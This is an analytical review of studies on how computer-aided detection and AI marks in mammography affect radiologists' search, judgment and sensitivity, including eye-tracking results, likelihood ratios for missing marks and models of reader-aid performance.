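
Two American papers had already reported results that suggested similar effects, although Alberdi and colleagues believed that nobody had reported such effects in radiology before. In *Soft-copy mammographic readings with different computer-assisted detection cuing environments* (Zheng 2001), seven radiologists read 120 cases under five conditions. One condition had no marks. In the other four, the researchers varied the proportion of abnormalities that were marked (90% or 50%) and the number of false marks per image (0.5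 or 2).

The radiologists performed better with the most accurate marks than with no marks. As the marks became less accurate, all seven performed worse and missed more of the abnormalities in unmarked areas. Whether radiologists find the cancers an aid misses may therefore depend on how accurate its other marks are, so a result for one product or threshold may not hold for another.

Poller, Zheng and colleagues (2002), in *Detecting abnormalities in noncued areas of digitized mammograms*, looked more closely at one reader, who ignored every marked region and reported only what was visible elsewhere. This reader found 76% of the abnormalities when the images had no marks, but only 43–60% of the unmarked ones when other areas had marks. The 76% seems to cover all the abnormalities, so the unmarked ones may just have been harder to see. A second result is stronger evidence that the marks affected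 detection. When the researchers increased the number of false marks from 0.5 to 2 per image, the reader found fewer abnormalities in the unmarked areas, despite deliberately ignoring the marked ones.

Gilbert, McGee and colleagues (2005) reached a more favourable conclusion about CAD in *The Effect of CAD Prompts on Reader Behaviour*. At two UK centres, single readers using CAD reread 10,267 mammograms from 1996. About 3% of the women had cancer or later developed it, which was much closer to the proportion in real screening than in any of the other experiments. The readers recalled 29 women whose cancers CAD had not prompted, including 21 whose cancers the original two readers had not detected. The team judged that missing prompts had not adversely influenced the readers.

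The 29 recalls show that readers can overrule the software when it marks nothing, but roughly 200 of the cancers had no correct prompt. Many of those were probably invisible in 1996. The experiment also had no session in which the same readers worked without CAD, and they might have recalled the same 29 women, or more, unaided.

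## How the absence of a mark changes search and judgment

In the Seattle experiment, the share of cancers without a CAD mark that radiologists found was about 7 percentage points lower when they used CAD than when they read the same mammograms without it. The missing marks may have led them to search the images less thoroughly and never look properly at the cancer, or to dismiss a lesion they had found but were unsure about.

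Readers may miss an unmarked cancer because they search less or because they more readily dismiss what they see. If they search less, they should look at the cancer fewer times, or not at all. If they dismiss it more readily, they may look at it for as long as before and still not recall the woman. This can happen even when the marks appear only after a full reading.

### Eye movements when AI misses a cancer

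Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tracked the eye movements of 10 NHS screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers read 60 cases unaided, then read them again six weeks later with Lunit's system, which marked every region it scored at 10 or more out of 100. The full paper appeared in *Radiology* in July 2026.

Forty of the 60 women had cancer, and the AI missed 14 of the cancers, though it may have marked the wrong place on some of those mammograms. It also placed false marks on 14 of the 20 cancer-free cases. The main changes all came in cases where the AI was wrong:

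| Measure | Unaided | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median sensitivity, cancers the AI missed | 71% | 39% |
| Fixations per second, cancers the AI missed | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Median specificity, cancer-free cases with false marks | 21% | 39% |
| Length of a fixation, cases with false marks | 0.56 s | 0.54 s |

A fixation is a moment when the gaze rests on one spot. Accounts of the study disagree about the last row. The conference abstract by Taib and colleagues reports shorter fixations for false marks, whereas AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports them for missed cancers. The abstract appears to be right, because a passage from the paper, quoted in Hall's *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (2026), describes a quicker and more superficial review of false marks. The reported change for missed cancers is therefore that readers fixated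 less often.

Taib and colleagues took this as a sign of reduced search effort that left lesions undetected. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the Milan radiologist Filippo Pesapane went further, writing that the eye-tracking had "explained the mechanism".

Detections fell by much more than the fixation rate. The fixation rate fell by about 6%, from 14 fixations to 13 over a 30-second reading, but the typical reader detected four or five fewer of the 14 cancers. If detections had fallen only in proportion to fixations, sensitivity would have dropped from 71% to about 66%, so the drop in fixations alone may not explain the missed cancers.

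An average over the whole examination could hide a larger change at the site of a cancer, since a reader could miss the cancer by losing the one fixation that would have landed on it. Testing this would require comparing how long readers looked at each missed lesion, as Kundel and Nodine did for lung nodules.

Readers could also have made fewer fixations because they had become less willing to report lesions, even if they had searched just as carefully to begin with. Readers in the study marked the regions that made them want to recall a woman, and someone about to report a lesion is likely to look at it again.

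The difference in fixation rate may also have been due to chance. Its p-value was 0.03, which means that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 3% of the time. But Taib and colleagues say that gaze changed only where the AI was wrong, so they presumably compared both the rate and the length of fixations in all four types of case. With eight independent comparisons, luck alone would produce at least one result that strong about one time in five.

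Reading times are weak evidence that readers search less when there are no marks. According to AuntMinnie, readers using AI took a median of 25 seconds on cases with no marks and 34 seconds on cases with four or more. However, mammograms with four or more marks probably have more on them to check, with or without AI.

### How much the order of reading matters

The evidence for the fall in sensitivity (p = 0.002) is much stronger than the evidence for the change in gaze, but AI may not account for all of the fall. Everyone in the Florence study read the cases unaided first and with AI second. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), a Swedish study, used the same order and the same six-week gap. Neither study had anyone read the cases twice unaided, which would have shown the effect of a second reading alone.

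Some evidence suggests that the readers simply needed stronger grounds to recall a woman the second time. Without AI, they recalled about 79% of the healthy women whose mammograms had false marks. This was a larger share than they recalled of the women whose cancers the AI missed, so they were recalling almost anything doubtful. With AI, they recalled about 61% of the same healthy women, although the AI had marked all of their mammograms. If the readers had been deferring to the marks, they should have recalled more of these women, not fewer.

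The odds of recall for these healthy women fell by a factor of about 2.4. If readers had become stricter by the same factor on every type of case, that alone would have lowered sensitivity on the missed cancers from 71% to about 50%. By this rough calculation, the AI's misses would account for about 11 of the 32 points, which is not far from the 7 points in Seattle.

But the AI may have caused both falls. Its marks carried scores, and readers could have taken a low score as reassurance. One cancer-free mammogram shown by AuntMinnie had three marks, two scored at 35% and one at 10%. Six of the 10 readers wrongly picked out a region for recall without AI, and only two did with it. The 26 cancers that the AI marked correctly offer a better test, because readers who had merely become less willing to recall women should have recalled fewer of those cancers too.

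According to Hall, Taib and colleagues also acknowledged that they tested only one company's product and that their readers, though experienced in mammography, had little experience of reading with AI. Neither limitation explains the fall, but readers who use an aid every day could come to rely on it more, or could learn where it fails.

### Less of the breast covered, but better accuracy

Radiologists can search less without missing more cancers. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger eye-tracking study in which 12 screening radiologists from 10 institutions read 150 examinations with and without AI. Half the women had cancer. Hall (2025) identifies the AI as Transpara.

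With AI, the radiologists' gaze covered 9.5% of the breast area, down from 11.1%. An area counted as covered if it lay within 2.5 degrees of visual angle of a fixation. This relative fall of about 14% is more than twice the relative fall in fixation rate that Taib's team found. The radiologists fixated on the lesion itself for 5.4 seconds, up from 4.4. They did not reach it any sooner, so the marks seem to have made them examine lesions for longer rather than find them faster.

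The readers' accuracy improved. The area under the curve, which measures how well readers separate women with cancer from women without it, rose from 0.93 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect. Sensitivity rose from 81.7% to 87.2%, but this increase fell just short of statistical significance. Specificity and reading time barely changed.

This result is compatible with the one from Nottingham. Taib's team deliberately included many cancers that the AI had missed, whereas Gommers and colleagues report sensitivity across all 75 cancers. If the AI marked most of those, readers could have detected more of the marked cancers and missed more of the few unmarked ones while average sensitivity still rose. A narrower search is efficient when the marks are in the right places, but it could also lead readers to miss a cancer in the part of the breast they skipped.

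In RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), Jessie Gommers said that low AI scores had probably reassured the radiologists and helped them move faster through clearly normal cases, while high scores made them look again. She acknowledged that relying too heavily on wrong AI output could lead to missed cancers, but considered the risk fairly low because the AI performs about as well as radiologists.

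The team also sorted the cancers that readers missed into search, recognition and decision errors, and this analysis is the most directly relevant to the two routes. A trade summary, *Sharper screening AI boosts radiologist accuracy and focus*, says that error rates were the same with and without AI, but it is weak evidence because it also wrongly says that coverage of the breast did not change.

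Marks do not always narrow the search. In a pilot study of chest X-rays, *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, radiologists who saw marks while reading found lesions sooner and looked at them for longer, but they also covered more of the lungs and took more time overall. However, laboratory work such as *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* links cues to searches that end too soon, and suggests the risk is greatest when marks are on screen from the start.

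### Seeing a lesion and letting it go

Some evidence that a missing prompt affects judgment comes from observing readers at work. Over about a month, researchers working with Alberdi and colleagues filmed readers using CAD, both in the UK trial and in everyday screening, and asked them to think aloud. Readers were told to use prompts only to direct their attention and to rely on their own judgment about recall, but they did not always do so. One looked at a dense breast and said that without the prompt she would "probably let it go", but that with it she would probably recall the woman. Others cited the absence of a prompt as evidence against recall.

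Readers also came to anticipate what the software would and would not mark. They often said they had expected a particular prompt and dismissed it because they had already judged the feature harmless. They also noticed when CAD failed to mark something obvious. Such readers might give a missing mark much more weight for types of lesion that the software usually catches than for types it often misses.

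These observations show that readers sometimes used CAD to help judge lesions, but not how often each of the two routes occurs. Thinking aloud captures only the reasons people can put into words, and a reader who stops searching a few seconds early has no lesion to talk about. Alberdi's team reported no evidence of reduced attention in the trial or the follow-up studies, but neither recorded eye movements, so they were poorly suited to detecting it.

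Alberdi and colleagues also examined uncertain decisions in the trial. They called the two intermediate answers, for cases that readers would want to discuss, "unconfident". Readers who were unconfident about a cancer-free case without CAD tended to move closer to "no recall" on that case with CAD. The researchers saw no such pattern for cancers. They suggested that readers were using missing prompts as reassurance about cases that had worried them.

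Some of this shift would have happened without CAD. Most readers do not recall most healthy women, so a reader who was unusually worried about a case in one reading will tend to be less worried in another. The analysis started from decisions that readers were not confident about without CAD, so it selected the readings most likely to shift in this direction.

The trial's 6-point fall in unnecessary recalls on cases without prompts avoids this problem because it covers all such cases, not only the ones that had worried someone. Where CAD placed false prompts, the rate of unnecessary recall went from 18.9% to 20.0%, a change small enough to be due to chance, so readers becoming stricter about recalls in general cannot explain the fall. But the fall doesn't show whether the absence of a prompt changed search or judgment, because a reader who searches less will also find fewer harmless features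 that look suspicious.

Readers sometimes dismiss cancers even when CAD has marked them. In 279 readings in the trial, or 12% of the relevant total, the reader did not recall a woman although CAD had put a prompt on her cancer. In 97 of these readings, the same reader had recalled her without CAD. Some readers may not have looked closely at the prompt, but the observers often saw readers consider prompts and reject them. Readers can presumably also dismiss an unmarked cancer that they have noticed, since the missing prompt gives them an extra reason to.

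In the 2026 study *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists gave their reasons for changing their assessment or their confidence after seeing the AI's output. Their reasons for changing an assessment were split fairly evenly between having overlooked something the AI highlighted, trusting the AI more than their own first judgment, and other or unclear reasons. But when they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. A reader already leaning towards "no recall" could also become more certain through trust in the AI, without looking again.

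### When AI gives the wrong assessment

Two experiments tested judgment by deliberately giving radiologists wrong grades on BI-RADS, a standard scale for grading mammogram findings. The experiments show that readers can defer to an aid, but a wrong grade is more explicit than a missing mark, so the results don't show how far readers will defer to an aid that marks nothing.

In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) describes how the first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that each group graded correctly:

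| Experience | Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists graded more mammograms correctly than the others did, but still fewer than half. The gaps in accuracy between correct and wrong suggestions may overstate the harm, however, because correct suggestions may have helped radiologists do better than they would have with no suggestion. A wrong grade also does not necessarily change whether a woman is recalled.

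The second experiment, by Pesapane's group at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan, comes closer to separating the two routes. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that six radiologists read 200 examinations three times, at least a month apart. They read them first unaided, then with AI, and finally with AI plus heatmaps showing which parts of the image had influenced the AI. Without telling the radiologists, the researchers moved 30% of the AI's grades up or down by one category.

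For half of the altered cases, the radiologists saw the AI's grade before making their own decision, and they followed the wrong grade in 65 of 180 readings (36%). For the other half, they read the mammogram first and then saw the grade. In 61 of those 180 readings (34%), they changed a correct first impression to match the AI's error.

The second figure is strong evidence that the AI affected judgment. These radiologists had already reached the right answer in their first reading, before the AI could influence them, so a shortened search cannot explain why they abandoned it. The first figure is harder to interpret because an altered grade was only one category away from the original, and a radiologist could have reached the same wrong grade independently.

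With heatmaps, the two rates fell to 18% and 17%. The heatmaps may have helped the radiologists see that the AI's grade had little basis in the image. But the heatmap session always came last, when they were seeing each examination for the third time, so familiarity could also have lowered the rates.

As in Dratsch's study, experience reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. With AI alone, the least experienced radiologists followed a wrong grade they had seen first in 41.7% of readings, and the most experienced did so in 30.0%. Each group had only two people, so the difference may reflect those individuals. The researchers present the results as a demonstration that wrong advice sways readers, not as an estimate of how often it does so in screening. Half the women had cancer, and the AI was wrong far more often than a working product would be.

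The evidence that aids change judgment is better than the evidence that they shorten the search, partly because judgment is easier to study. Researchers can ask a reader to commit to an answer and then see whether it changes, but they have no first answer to compare if the reader never noticed the cancer.

### When a missing mark is good evidence

Being reassured by a missing mark may be sensible. Alberdi and colleagues raised this objection themselves, citing research on warning systems in which ignoring a hazard that triggered no alarm could be worth the occasional mistake. In their 2005 paper, they added that readers might be psychologically unable to follow an instruction to give missing prompts no weight, and that the instruction might also be wrong if missing prompts are informative.

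How much weight it deserves depends on the likelihood ratio of "no mark":

likelihood ratio = P(no mark given cancer) ÷ P(no mark given no cancer)

A likelihood ratio of 1 means that a missing mark doesn't change the odds of cancer. The closer the ratio is to 0, the more a missing mark lowers those odds. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the ratio. For example, a reader who thinks there is a 5% chance of cancer puts the odds at 1 to 19. If the ratio is 0.35, the odds fall to 0.35 to 19, or a 1.8% chance.

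The 2004 paper gives only a range for the number of unmarked mammograms in each set of the UK trial. The ranges imply that CAD left four or five of the 60 cancers and about 25 of the 120 cancer-free cases unmarked. The paper gives exact counts for Study 1, the follow-up experiment with many CAD misses.

The Californian study of Transpara can supply the share of missed cancers for a current product. The false-alarm counts in Hall imply that about 86% of cancer-free examinations in that study had no flag at the stricter threshold and 59% at the looser one.

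| Aid and setting | Cancers with no mark or flag | Cancer-free cases with no mark or flag | Likelihood ratio | A 5% suspicion becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageChecker, UK trial | about 7.5% | about 21% | 0.35 | 1.8% |
| ImageChecker, Study 1 | 30% | 60% | 0.50 | 2.6% |
| Transpara, elevated risk only | 25.6% | 86% | 0.30 | 1.5% |
| Transpara, elevated or intermediate risk | 6% | 59% | 0.10 | 0.5% |

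The readers in Study 1 had learned about CAD in the trial. The first two rows suggest that a missing mark was weaker evidence against cancer in the new set than the trial had given them reason to expect. The difference between the two ratios is uncertain because the trial's ratio is based on four or five cancers and could have been anywhere from about 0.3 to nearly 0.5.

The new set contained more cancers, which was a larger problem for those readers. Cancers made up 33% of unmarked cases, up from about 15% in the trial, and would have made up 26% even if the likelihood ratio had stayed at 0.35. Readers who applied what they had learned in the trial would therefore have been too easily reassured by the absence of a mark, mostly because they did not know how common cancer was in the new set.

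A missing mark was even less reassuring in the Nottingham test set. The AI missed 14 of 40 cancers (35%) and placed no false marks on 6 of 20 cancer-free cases (30%). If all 14 missed cancers had no marks at all, the likelihood ratio for a missing mark was about 1.2, so a missing mark did not make cancer less likely. If half of them had marks elsewhere, the ratio was about 0.6. In either case, a reader who relied on missing marks as much as is justified in ordinary screening would have done badly.

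The case for relying on the absence of a mark is much stronger in ordinary screening. Among 1,000 women whose mammograms each show something a reader thinks has a 5% chance of being cancer, 50 would have cancer. If the reader dismissed every case that Transpara left unflagged at the looser threshold, about 557 healthy women would avoid recall and 3 cancers would be missed. At the stricter threshold, about 820 healthy women would avoid recall, but 13 cancers would be missed. Recalling the unflagged women would therefore mean recalling 63 or more healthy women for each extra cancer found, which is poor by the standard of English services, which recall about three for every cancer they find.

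The threshold therefore affects both how many cancers go unmarked and what readers should conclude from a missing mark. At the looser threshold, a missing Transpara flag provides three times as strong evidence against cancer as it does at the stricter one. A reader who moved from a clinic with the looser threshold to one with the stricter threshold, and kept dismissing unflagged cases as confidently as before, would miss four times as many unflagged cancers.

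### Why doubtful lesions are different

CAD is less likely to mark the cancers a reader doubts than other cancers, although the calculation assumes that it is equally likely to mark both. When readers in the UK trial assessed women with cancer without using CAD, the software had failed to mark the cancer correctly in 14% of the readings that led to recall and 58% of those that did not, according to the counts in Alberdi and colleagues. The absence of a mark is therefore weaker evidence against cancer when the reader is in doubt.

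For the interval cancers in the study of Lunit's system by Nanaa, Gilbert and colleagues, the likelihood ratio of "no flag" works out at about 0.8, so a 5% suspicion of cancer would fall only to 4%. Many of these cancers were probably invisible on the mammogram, so the right ratio for a faint but visible lesion likely lies between 0.8 and the figures in the table.

The ratios for Transpara describe whole examinations, but a reader looking at a particular lesion wants to know what the absence of a mark at that spot means. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, the AI marked the wrong place for 11 of 46 interval cancers. All 11 examinations had a flag, but a reader who had noticed the cancer would have found no mark on it.

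A reader can also count the same evidence twice. Suppose she sees no marks, searches a little less carefully than usual, and estimates a 5% chance of cancer in one area. If she then lowers that to 1.5% because the area has no mark, the missing mark has affected both her search and her judgment. The adjustment is valid only if she reached the 5% estimate without being influenced by the aid.

The likelihood ratio may also change over time at a single clinic. In an editorial quoted by Hall, the Vienna radiologist Paola Clauser warned that experienced readers used to an AI system performing well may not notice when an update to the software or the mammography machine changes its performance. If an update doubled the share of cancers the system left unmarked, with no change in its false alarms, the likelihood ratio would also double. In a programme where fewer than one woman in a hundred has cancer,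 a reader could read thousands of unmarked mammograms before seeing enough missed cancers to notice the change.

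## Why an average effect near zero can hide lost cancers

The UK trial of ImageChecker found no average effect on sensitivity, but CAD may still have changed which cancers readers found. If readers find more of the cancers an aid marks and fewer of those it misses, the two effects can cancel out in the average. The City University group that did the follow-up studies separated these effects with methods engineers use to predict when a system of several parts will fail.

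### The reader and the aid as one system

Engineers often make a system safer by adding a second component to catch the first one's failures. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, considered whether CAD works this way. In the simplest model, the reader and the software search the mammogram separately. The reader examines anything that either of them notices, then decides alone whether it is cancer. In this model, CAD cannot make a reader overlook a cancer, because prompts only add to what the reader would have examined anyway.

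The team thought this was too optimistic. Readers and software tend to find the same cancers difficult. If each missed 20% of cancers and their misses were unrelated, both would miss only 4%, but if they missed the same ones, that could rise to 20%. Readers may also search and judge differently once CAD is in use.

They therefore turned to a model that assumes nothing about how the aid affects the reader. It simply splits the cancers by whether the aid put a mark in the right place:

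chance of a miss = (share marked × chance the reader misses a marked cancer) + (share not marked × chance the reader misses one of the rest)

"The rest" includes both unmarked and wrongly marked cancers. Strigini and colleagues warned that a reader given wrong advice may perform worse or better than one given none, so measuring the aid's effect requires comparing each miss rate with the unaided miss rate on the same cancers.

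Call the share of cancers that the aid marks *p*, the gain in reader sensitivity on those cancers *g*, and the loss on the rest *l*. Then:

net change in sensitivity = pg − (1 − p)l

The aid breaks even when the two terms are equal, which happens when:

g = l(1 − p) ÷ p

The UK trial supplies all three values from one set of readings. CAD marked 75% of the cancers. *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2005) reports that readers missed 14.0% of the marked cancers without CAD and 12.4% with it, a gain of 1.6 percentage points. They missed 57.1% of the unmarked cancers without CAD and 59.4% with it, a loss of 2.3 points. The net change is 0.75 × 1.6 − 0.25 × 2.3, a gain of about 0.6 points. Neither the gain nor the loss was statistically significant, so these figures are more useful as an example of the calculation than as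 a measurement of CAD's effect.

Readers obtained little of the possible benefit from CAD. Without CAD, they missed 741 cancers in nearly 3,000 readings, and CAD had marked the cancer in 314 of those. If readers had recalled every marked cancer and still recalled all the cancers they found without CAD, sensitivity would have risen by 10.5 percentage points.

Across individual decisions, readers recalled a cancer only with CAD in 220 cases (gains) and only without it in 202 (losses). Not all the losses can be attributed to CAD, because readers often change their decision when they read the same mammogram twice. An effect of the missing marks can only be seen by comparing gains with losses. There were 147 gains and 113 losses on cancers that CAD marked, and 73 gains and 89 losses on those it did not.

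### How much help would offset the loss

Suppose a current AI aid marks 86% of cancers, and readers using it recall the unmarked ones at a rate 32 percentage points lower than they would unaided. Out of 1,000 cancers, the aid would leave 140 unmarked, and readers would miss about 45 of these that they would have recalled without it. To make up for that, they would have to recall 45 more of the 860 marked cancers, a gain of about 5.2 percentage points.

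The two inputs come from different studies. The 86% is from the Korean study of invasive cancers, in which AI missed 14% (Breast360). According to RSNA, that study counted a cancer as missed unless the software had located it precisely, which is the definition the formula needs. The 32 points are the fall that Taib and colleagues measured in Nottingham on a test set enriched with cancers the AI had missed, and the AI may not account for all of it. The fall is also a difference between medians, whereas the formula strictly needs means. The 5.2 points are therefore an example of the arithmetic, not a target for a particular product.

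The answer changes a great deal with either input. In this table, the losses of 7 and 15 points come from the Seattle experiment and the City group's follow-up studies after the visibility check. The shares of cancers marked come from AI-STREAM, the Korean study, the UK trial and the Nottingham test set.

| Share of cancers marked | Gain needed if the loss is 7 points | If the loss is 15 points | If the loss is 32 points |
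|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.8 | 1.7 | 3.6 |
| 86% | 1.1 | 2.4 | 5.2 |
| 75% | 2.3 | 5.0 | 10.7 |
| 65% | 3.8 | 8.1 | 17.2 |

The required gain is proportional to the loss, so halving the loss halves the gain. It also depends strongly on the share of cancers marked. If that share falls from 86% to 75%, the required gain roughly doubles, because there are more unmarked cancers to lose and fewer marked ones on which to make up the loss.

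Some of these gains would be impossible, because readers cannot gain more on marked cancers than they miss unaided. In the UK trial they missed 14.0% unaided, so they could not have gained 17.2 points from the prompts. The actual gains with older CAD were much smaller, at 1.6 points in the UK trial and 0.4 in Seattle for cancers diagnosed within a year.

Both inputs also have to describe the same group of cancers. Adding interval cancers that nobody could have seen would lower the share marked, so the gain required in the table would seem larger. But it would also lower the average loss, because the lack of a prompt cannot make readers miss a cancer they would never have found.

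You also can't safely change one input and assume the others stay the same. Strigini and colleagues pointed out that readers might unconsciously pay less attention when an aid is more dependable. If an improved aid missed 7% of cancers instead of 14%, but readers became twice as likely to lose the cancers it missed, the number lost would be the same. But Strigini and colleagues also thought that readers might see too few of the aid's misses to notice the improvement.

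Marking a larger share of cancers doesn't necessarily bring a larger gain either. Strigini and colleagues illustrated this with invented but realistic numbers for a population in which nine cancers in ten are easy. Readers miss 14% of the easy cancers if CAD marks them and 18% if it does not. For difficult cancers, the figures are 40% and 90%. Readers miss 18.9% of all cancers when CAD marks about 90% of them.

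Suppose the designers can cut CAD's misses to a tenth of their former level, but only for either easy or difficult cancers. If they choose the easy ones, CAD marks about 95% of all cancers and readers miss 18.7%. If they choose the difficult ones, CAD marks only about 93%, but readers miss 17.1%. The second version is more useful despite its lower sensitivity, because its extra marks are on cancers that readers would often miss.

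This assumes that a correct mark would itself lower the miss rate from 90% to 40%. The team acknowledged that the gap might instead arise because the "difficult" group mixes very difficult cancers that both reader and software miss with others that both tend to find. In that case, improving the software would help less.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) makes a related but more general argument. It divides the benefit of AI assistance into the value of information the person did not already have and a penalty for using the AI's signal imperfectly. When the AI mostly duplicates what the person knows, the penalty is so large that it is always better to let one of them decide alone.

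### Gains and losses fall on different women

At break-even in the example, computer-aided detection leads readers to recall 45 women whose cancers they would have missed without it, and to send home 45 others whose cancers they would have found. Alberdi and colleagues mention this possibility as a transfer of risk between categories of patients. The programme's sensitivity would not change.

The cancers lost probably differ from those gained, so the exchange may not be fair. Those lost would be among the cancers that AI tends to miss, which in the Korean study were smaller and less advanced on average, so delaying their detection might do less harm than delaying detection of the cancers gained. But dense tissue was the most common reason for the misses that radiologists considered avoidable. Women with dense breasts already benefit less from mammography, and a programme could reasonably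 object to an aid that widened this gap, even if the total number of cancers found stayed the same.

The Swedish reader study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues reports gains and losses in detection separately. Two radiologists read each of 758 examinations, half of them from women with cancer, and settled their disagreements by discussion. With AI, they detected 16 cancers that they had missed without it, but missed 39 that they had detected without it. The net loss was 23 of 379 cancers, and sensitivity fell from 81% to 75%.

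Specificity rose from 67% to 86% in the same study, so the readers recalled far fewer women, both with and without cancer. As in Nottingham, the AI session came second, and a general change in the readers' strictness could account for many of the 39 losses. Even so, the net figure of 23 fewer cancers obscures a change that affected 55 women with cancer. To attribute the losses to missing marks, you would also need to know how many of the 39 cancers the AI had failed to mark.

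### Which readers CAD helped and which it hindered

Readers differ as well as cancers, and Taylor's team had looked for a difference in the UK trial. They found no evidence that CAD affected more and less able readers differently. In their 2013 reanalysis, Povyakalo and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by considering the reader's ability and the difficulty of the cancer together. They worked as follows:

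1. They scored each cancer's difficulty as the share of readers who missed it without CAD. Eighteen of the 60 cancers scored zero because all 50 readers had recalled them.
2. They scored each reader's ability to discriminate as the share of cancers recalled minus the share of cancer-free cases recalled, again without CAD. A perfect reader would score 1, and one who recalled women at random would score 0. The actual scores ran from 0.37 to 0.76.
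3. They fitted two logistic regressions, one to the readings with CAD and one to those without. Each estimated the chance that a reader of a given ability would recall a cancer of a given difficulty. A stepwise procedure chose the terms in each equation, adding one only if it improved the fit by more than a penalty for extra complexity.
4. They subtracted the second estimate from the first, which gave a map of CAD's apparent effect for every combination of ability and difficulty.
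5. They used the map to choose dividing lines between groups, then went back to the original decisions and compared the groups' sensitivity with and without CAD.

Six readers were in the highly discriminating group and 44 in the less discriminating group. Of the cancers, 45 were classed as easy and 15 as difficult. With CAD, the less discriminating readers found 1.6 percentage points more of the easy cancers (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8), while the highly discriminating readers found 14.5 points fewer of the difficult ones (3.4 to 25.7).

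The loss per reading is much larger than the gain, but it applies to far fewer readings. The gain is about 32 extra detections in 1,977 readings, and the loss is about 13 in 89. The net gain of 19 is close to the trial's overall surplus of 18 detections, so the effects in the other two combinations of readers and cancers must have roughly balanced out.

Thirteen readings by six people are weak evidence that CAD harms the best readers. Povyakalo and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory. They used the data to choose the equations and then placed the dividing lines between groups where the effect seemed to change, which tends to exaggerate the difference between the groups. The confidence intervals do not account for these choices. A second regression, fitted directly to the decisions that CAD had helped or hindered, gave a similar map, but it used the same readings, so it could not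 show whether the pattern would recur with new ones.

Regression to the mean may also explain part of the drop. The researchers picked the six best readers by their results without CAD, and some of those results will have been partly due to luck that would not be repeated in the session with CAD. Povyakalo and colleagues doubted that this had much influence, because readers' ability scores were not significantly correlated with their sensitivity. But the correlation was close to significance (p = 0.08), and the six had recalled 40% of the difficult cancers unaided, compared with about 31% for all 50 readers. If that lead was entirely luck, their sensitivity would probably have dropped by about 10 points on another reading, with or without CAD, leaving only four or five of the 14.5 points to explain.

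Some of the lead was presumably skill, so luck probably contributed less. Luck is a weaker explanation for the gain among the other 44 readers, because they made up most of the sample and their unaided sensitivity on the easy cancers (89.8%) was close to the overall average of 90.1%.

The pattern fits the idea that missing marks cause losses. CAD had correctly marked 37 of the 45 easy cancers but only 4 of the 15 difficult ones. (These add up to 41, although the paper elsewhere gives 45 correctly marked cancers.) The less discriminating readers therefore had useful prompts on the easy cancers, while the highly discriminating readers had the most to lose on the difficult ones because they were more likely to find them unaided. But when the cancers CAD had marked and those it had missed were analysed separately, the highly discriminating readers' results did not change significantly on either.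 The harm is therefore associated with difficult cancers, and its link to missing marks is an inference.

### What readers did with individual prompts

A simpler explanation for the trial's result would be that readers ignored the prompts, perhaps because so many were false. To test this, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008), in *CAD in mammography*, used the paper forms on which readers had drawn where each suspicious feature was and rated how suspicious it looked. They traced CAD's prompts and an expert's outline of each cancer onto transparent film, then laid the film over each reader's drawing to see which marks overlapped.

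The researchers set aside 14 obvious cancers that every reader had recalled both times, and one case with missing paperwork. The remaining 45 mammograms contained 82 features that indicated cancer, since one tumour can produce several signs or appear in both views. CAD had correctly prompted 48, missed 33 and labelled one as the wrong type.

With CAD, readers judged the correctly prompted features suspicious 2.0 percentage points more often than without it, and the other features 3.7 points less often. Both changes were statistically significant. Across all features, the rate fell by 0.4 points, which was not statistically significant, so anyone who saw only this average would have concluded that CAD had no effect. The average is so small because CAD correctly prompted 48 of the 82 features, or 58.5%, and 0.585 × 2.0 − 0.415 × 3.7 is about −0.4.

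False prompts influenced readers too. When CAD prompted something that was not cancer, readers were 12.3 percentage points more likely to mark it on the form and 4.9 points more likely to call it suspicious, which is hard to reconcile with readers ignoring the prompts.

Trials normally credit a reader with finding a cancer if the reader recalls the woman, but the forms showed that in about 13.5% of the recalls for these 45 cancers, the feature that had most worried the reader was not the cancer. Alberdi and colleagues called these false-target recalls. Such a recall might still lead to a diagnosis, because the assessment clinic examines the woman further, but the clinic would start by investigating the wrong place.

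False-target recalls could make CAD look better than it is. Suppose a reader recognises a cancer when working unaided, but overlooks it when CAD misses it and prompts a harmless shadow instead. If the reader recalls the woman because of the shadow, the count of recalled cancers stays the same. The trial had 196 false-target recalls with CAD and 196 without, so they did not bias the overall comparison. But only 78 involved the same reader and the same cancer both times, so many individual decisions had changed.

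The 13.5% depends on what counts as identifying the cancer and on one expert's judgment of where each cancer was. It would also be lower if it included the 14 obvious cancers. None of this affects the argument that a recall and a correctly located cancer are different outcomes, and that an aid designed to point at locations needs to be judged on both.

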